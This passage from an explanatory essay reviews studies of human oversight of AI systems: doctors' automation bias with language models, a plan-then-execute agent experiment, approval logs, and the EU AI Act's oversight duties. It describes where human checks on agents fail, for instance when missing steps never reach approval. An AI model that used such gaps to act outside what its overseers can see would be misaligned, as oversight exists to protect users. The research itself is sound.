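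Doctors can also waste good advice from a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial published in 2024, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without access to a model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. Today's models are much stronger, so doctors who use them the same way may be wasting more good advice.

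It isn't clear why the clinicians in the mammogram study deferred so much more than those in the MRI study. The run of ten correct suggestions probably helped build trust, and the MRI radiologists had recorded their own answer before they saw any advice. If this order is the main reason, a hospital could change how often its doctors follow an AI just by changing when they see its answer. But doctors who follow wrong advice less often might also reject correct advice more often.

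Written cases also differ from a consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of language models with doctors have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. In a consultation, the doctor has to decide what to ask, and bad advice could stop her from asking the question that would have shown it was wrong. A trial that supplies the facts in advance can't measure this effect.

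*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is a newer trial that tests two kinds of transparency, a performance metric and confidence information, on professionals doing a task they know. It randomly assigned 72 AI-trained doctors to two groups. All of them assessed six cases with recommendations from a language model, half of which contained planted errors. According to the registry entry on Syfrah, one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a colour for each recommendation showing how confident to be in it. Because the other group saw neither, the trial can test the combined effect of the two but not the effect of each.

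### When there is no single answer to accept

Suppose a school secretary asks an AI agent to arrange a class trip. The agent compares museums, checks the school calendar, books a coach, writes to the parents and pays a deposit. She never gets a single output to accept or reject, so H and F no longer have an obvious meaning. She might approve 19 good steps and one bad one that could ruin the trip.

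Each kind of transparency takes a different form with AI agents. Two things serve as explanations: the plan an agent writes before it starts, and its reasoning trace, which is the text a model produces as it works through a problem. Like other written rationales, both can be plausible without being faithful. The agent may also fail to carry out its plan correctly.

Permission settings divide the work between the secretary and the agent. She might let it search freely but require it to ask before it spends money. This is adaptable allocation based on how much harm an action could do rather than on who is more likely to get it right. It saves her from approving dozens of harmless searches. However, if the agent misreads the calendar early on, it may later ask permission to pay the correct price for a coach on the wrong day, and the request may look normal to her.

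An agent's accuracy is also hard to state as a single figure. If each of 20 steps has a 98 percent chance of being right, and the agent never notices its own mistakes, it will get the whole trip right only 67 percent of the time (0.98 to the power of 20). Both figures are correct, but a user told 98 percent would have reason to check much less than a user told 67 percent. Confidence information has the same problem, since an agent can be rightly confident about every step and still have a one in three chance of getting the trip wrong.

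Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, argue that researchers should judge how people and AI work together over a whole interaction instead of one output at a time. They describe a programmer who accepts a coding assistant's suggestions to save time, checks more carefully after some turn out wrong, and relaxes again once the assistant seems reliable. Her average acceptance rate would not show these changes. An assistant that stops to ask a question may annoy her at the time but still lead to better code. They base their argument on a workshop and earlier research, and don't test any of it in an experiment.

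### Editing the plan and approving the steps

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) ran such an experiment in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They recruited 248 people online to complete six everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's. The agent first wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. The actions were simulated, so no real money moved.

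The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups of about 60. The first group left everything to the agent. The second could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. The third couldn't change the plan but reviewed each action before the agent took it, and could approve it, give feedback or specify a different action. The fourth could edit the plan and also reviewed each action. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan and, later, whether they trusted the execution to give the right result.

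Three of the agent's initial plans were sound and three were flawed. The table shows how often each group ended up with the right result.

| Task | Initial plan | Agent alone | Reviewed actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
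| Alarm | Sound | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Return flights | Sound | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The differences between the averages could be due to chance, but there were real effects on individual tasks. In the currency task, the plan put two trades into one step, and the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed a trade. Some people who could edit the plan noticed this and split the step. In the Japan trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who reviewed its actions sometimes corrected the choice. But in the alarm task, where the plan was already sound, editing it led to significantly worse results.

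This pattern fits the break-even condition. People had little to lose by stepping in when the agent nearly always failed, but when it was right 95 percent of the time, as in the alarm task, they had few mistakes to catch and many chances to introduce new ones. More tasks will resemble the alarm task as agents improve.

The currency task also shows a limit of approving actions one by one. Nobody who could only review actions got it right, because the missing trade never came up for approval and the software didn't let them add a step. The school secretary would have the same problem if every request her agent sent her was correct but it never asked the parents about allergies.

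Taking part didn't make people's trust better calibrated. In the study by He and colleagues, trust counted as calibrated if someone trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. All four groups scored about 50 percent, the score someone would get by trusting all six original plans. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plans, the published averages imply that people trusted 87 percent of both the sound plans and the flawed ones. They could tell almost no difference between the two, perhaps because the flawed plans were also neatly organised and covered most of what the task required.

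This measure is a little harsh, because a flawed plan didn't always lead to a bad result. Working alone, the agent completed the credit card payment correctly 78 percent of the time from a flawed plan, but the trip to Japan only 6 percent of the time from a sound one. Someone who trusted the first plan and distrusted the second would have predicted the results well but scored 0 on both. Even so, people's trust in the execution, which the researchers compared with the actual result, was no better calibrated in the groups that reviewed actions.

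People who took part in both planning and execution reported a heavier workload. Those who edited plans were less confident in the plans, and those who reviewed actions were less confident in the execution. Lower confidence might have been useful if it had been limited to cases where the agent was wrong, but their trust was no more accurate than that of people who had watched the agent do everything.

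The experiment shares most of the limits of other studies with volunteers. The bonus for a sound plan or a correct result was only five pence, and a wrong flight had no other consequences for participants. People with a real trip at stake might read the plan more carefully, but they might also read it less carefully if an agent had arranged their last 30 trips without a problem. A half-hour session can't show which effect is stronger.

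### What approvals and interruptions reveal

An agent's software can record how often users approve its actions, let the agent proceed without asking, or interrupt it. These records come from people doing their own work, so some of the doubts about laboratory studies don't apply. But like any acceptance rate, they usually don't show whether the agent's action was right.

People in the plan-then-execute experiment intervened often. Of the 124 who reviewed actions, 114 tried to change at least one. Together they specified their own action 445 times and gave the agent feedback 254 times, almost one intervention per task. But the group that only reviewed actions did no better overall than the group that left everything to the agent, so these counts alone don't show that users were watching closely.

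Automatic approval is an equally ambiguous sign of vigilance. Someone who turns off approval requests may have stopped paying attention, or may have decided to review the finished work instead of each step. She might catch more mistakes this way than someone who approves every step without reading it. If users interrupt the agent more often, they may have become more vigilant, or the agent may have become worse.

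To tell these apart, a developer would need to have experts check a random sample of actions, including those users approved, and then compare how often users approved the right actions and the wrong ones. For long tasks, the sample should also include finished results, because a missing step leaves no action to check.

### Oversight beyond the individual user

If a user can't follow every step, other people can do some of the checking later. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or stops a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns across many cases and then change the system. They add a layer for compliance with laws and contracts. At the school, the secretary would approve payments as they came up, and someone else would compare last term's bookings with what the teachers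 had asked for. That person could find out that the agent often misreads the calendar, even if each payment had looked fine.

Spreading the work like this could also encourage loafing if the secretary and the reviewer each count on the other to catch serious mistakes. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. The volunteers who could approve currency trades but couldn't add the missing one faced a mild form of this problem.

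European law relies on both accuracy information and human vigilance. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, to supply instructions that state how accurate the system is and how they measured this. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it, override its output and stop it. It also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. These duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

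The evidence gives little reason to think awareness will be enough. The doctors who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output had just spent 20 hours learning about the strengths and weaknesses of such models. A single accuracy figure may not help much either, since it mainly shifted people's bias in the face-matching experiment.
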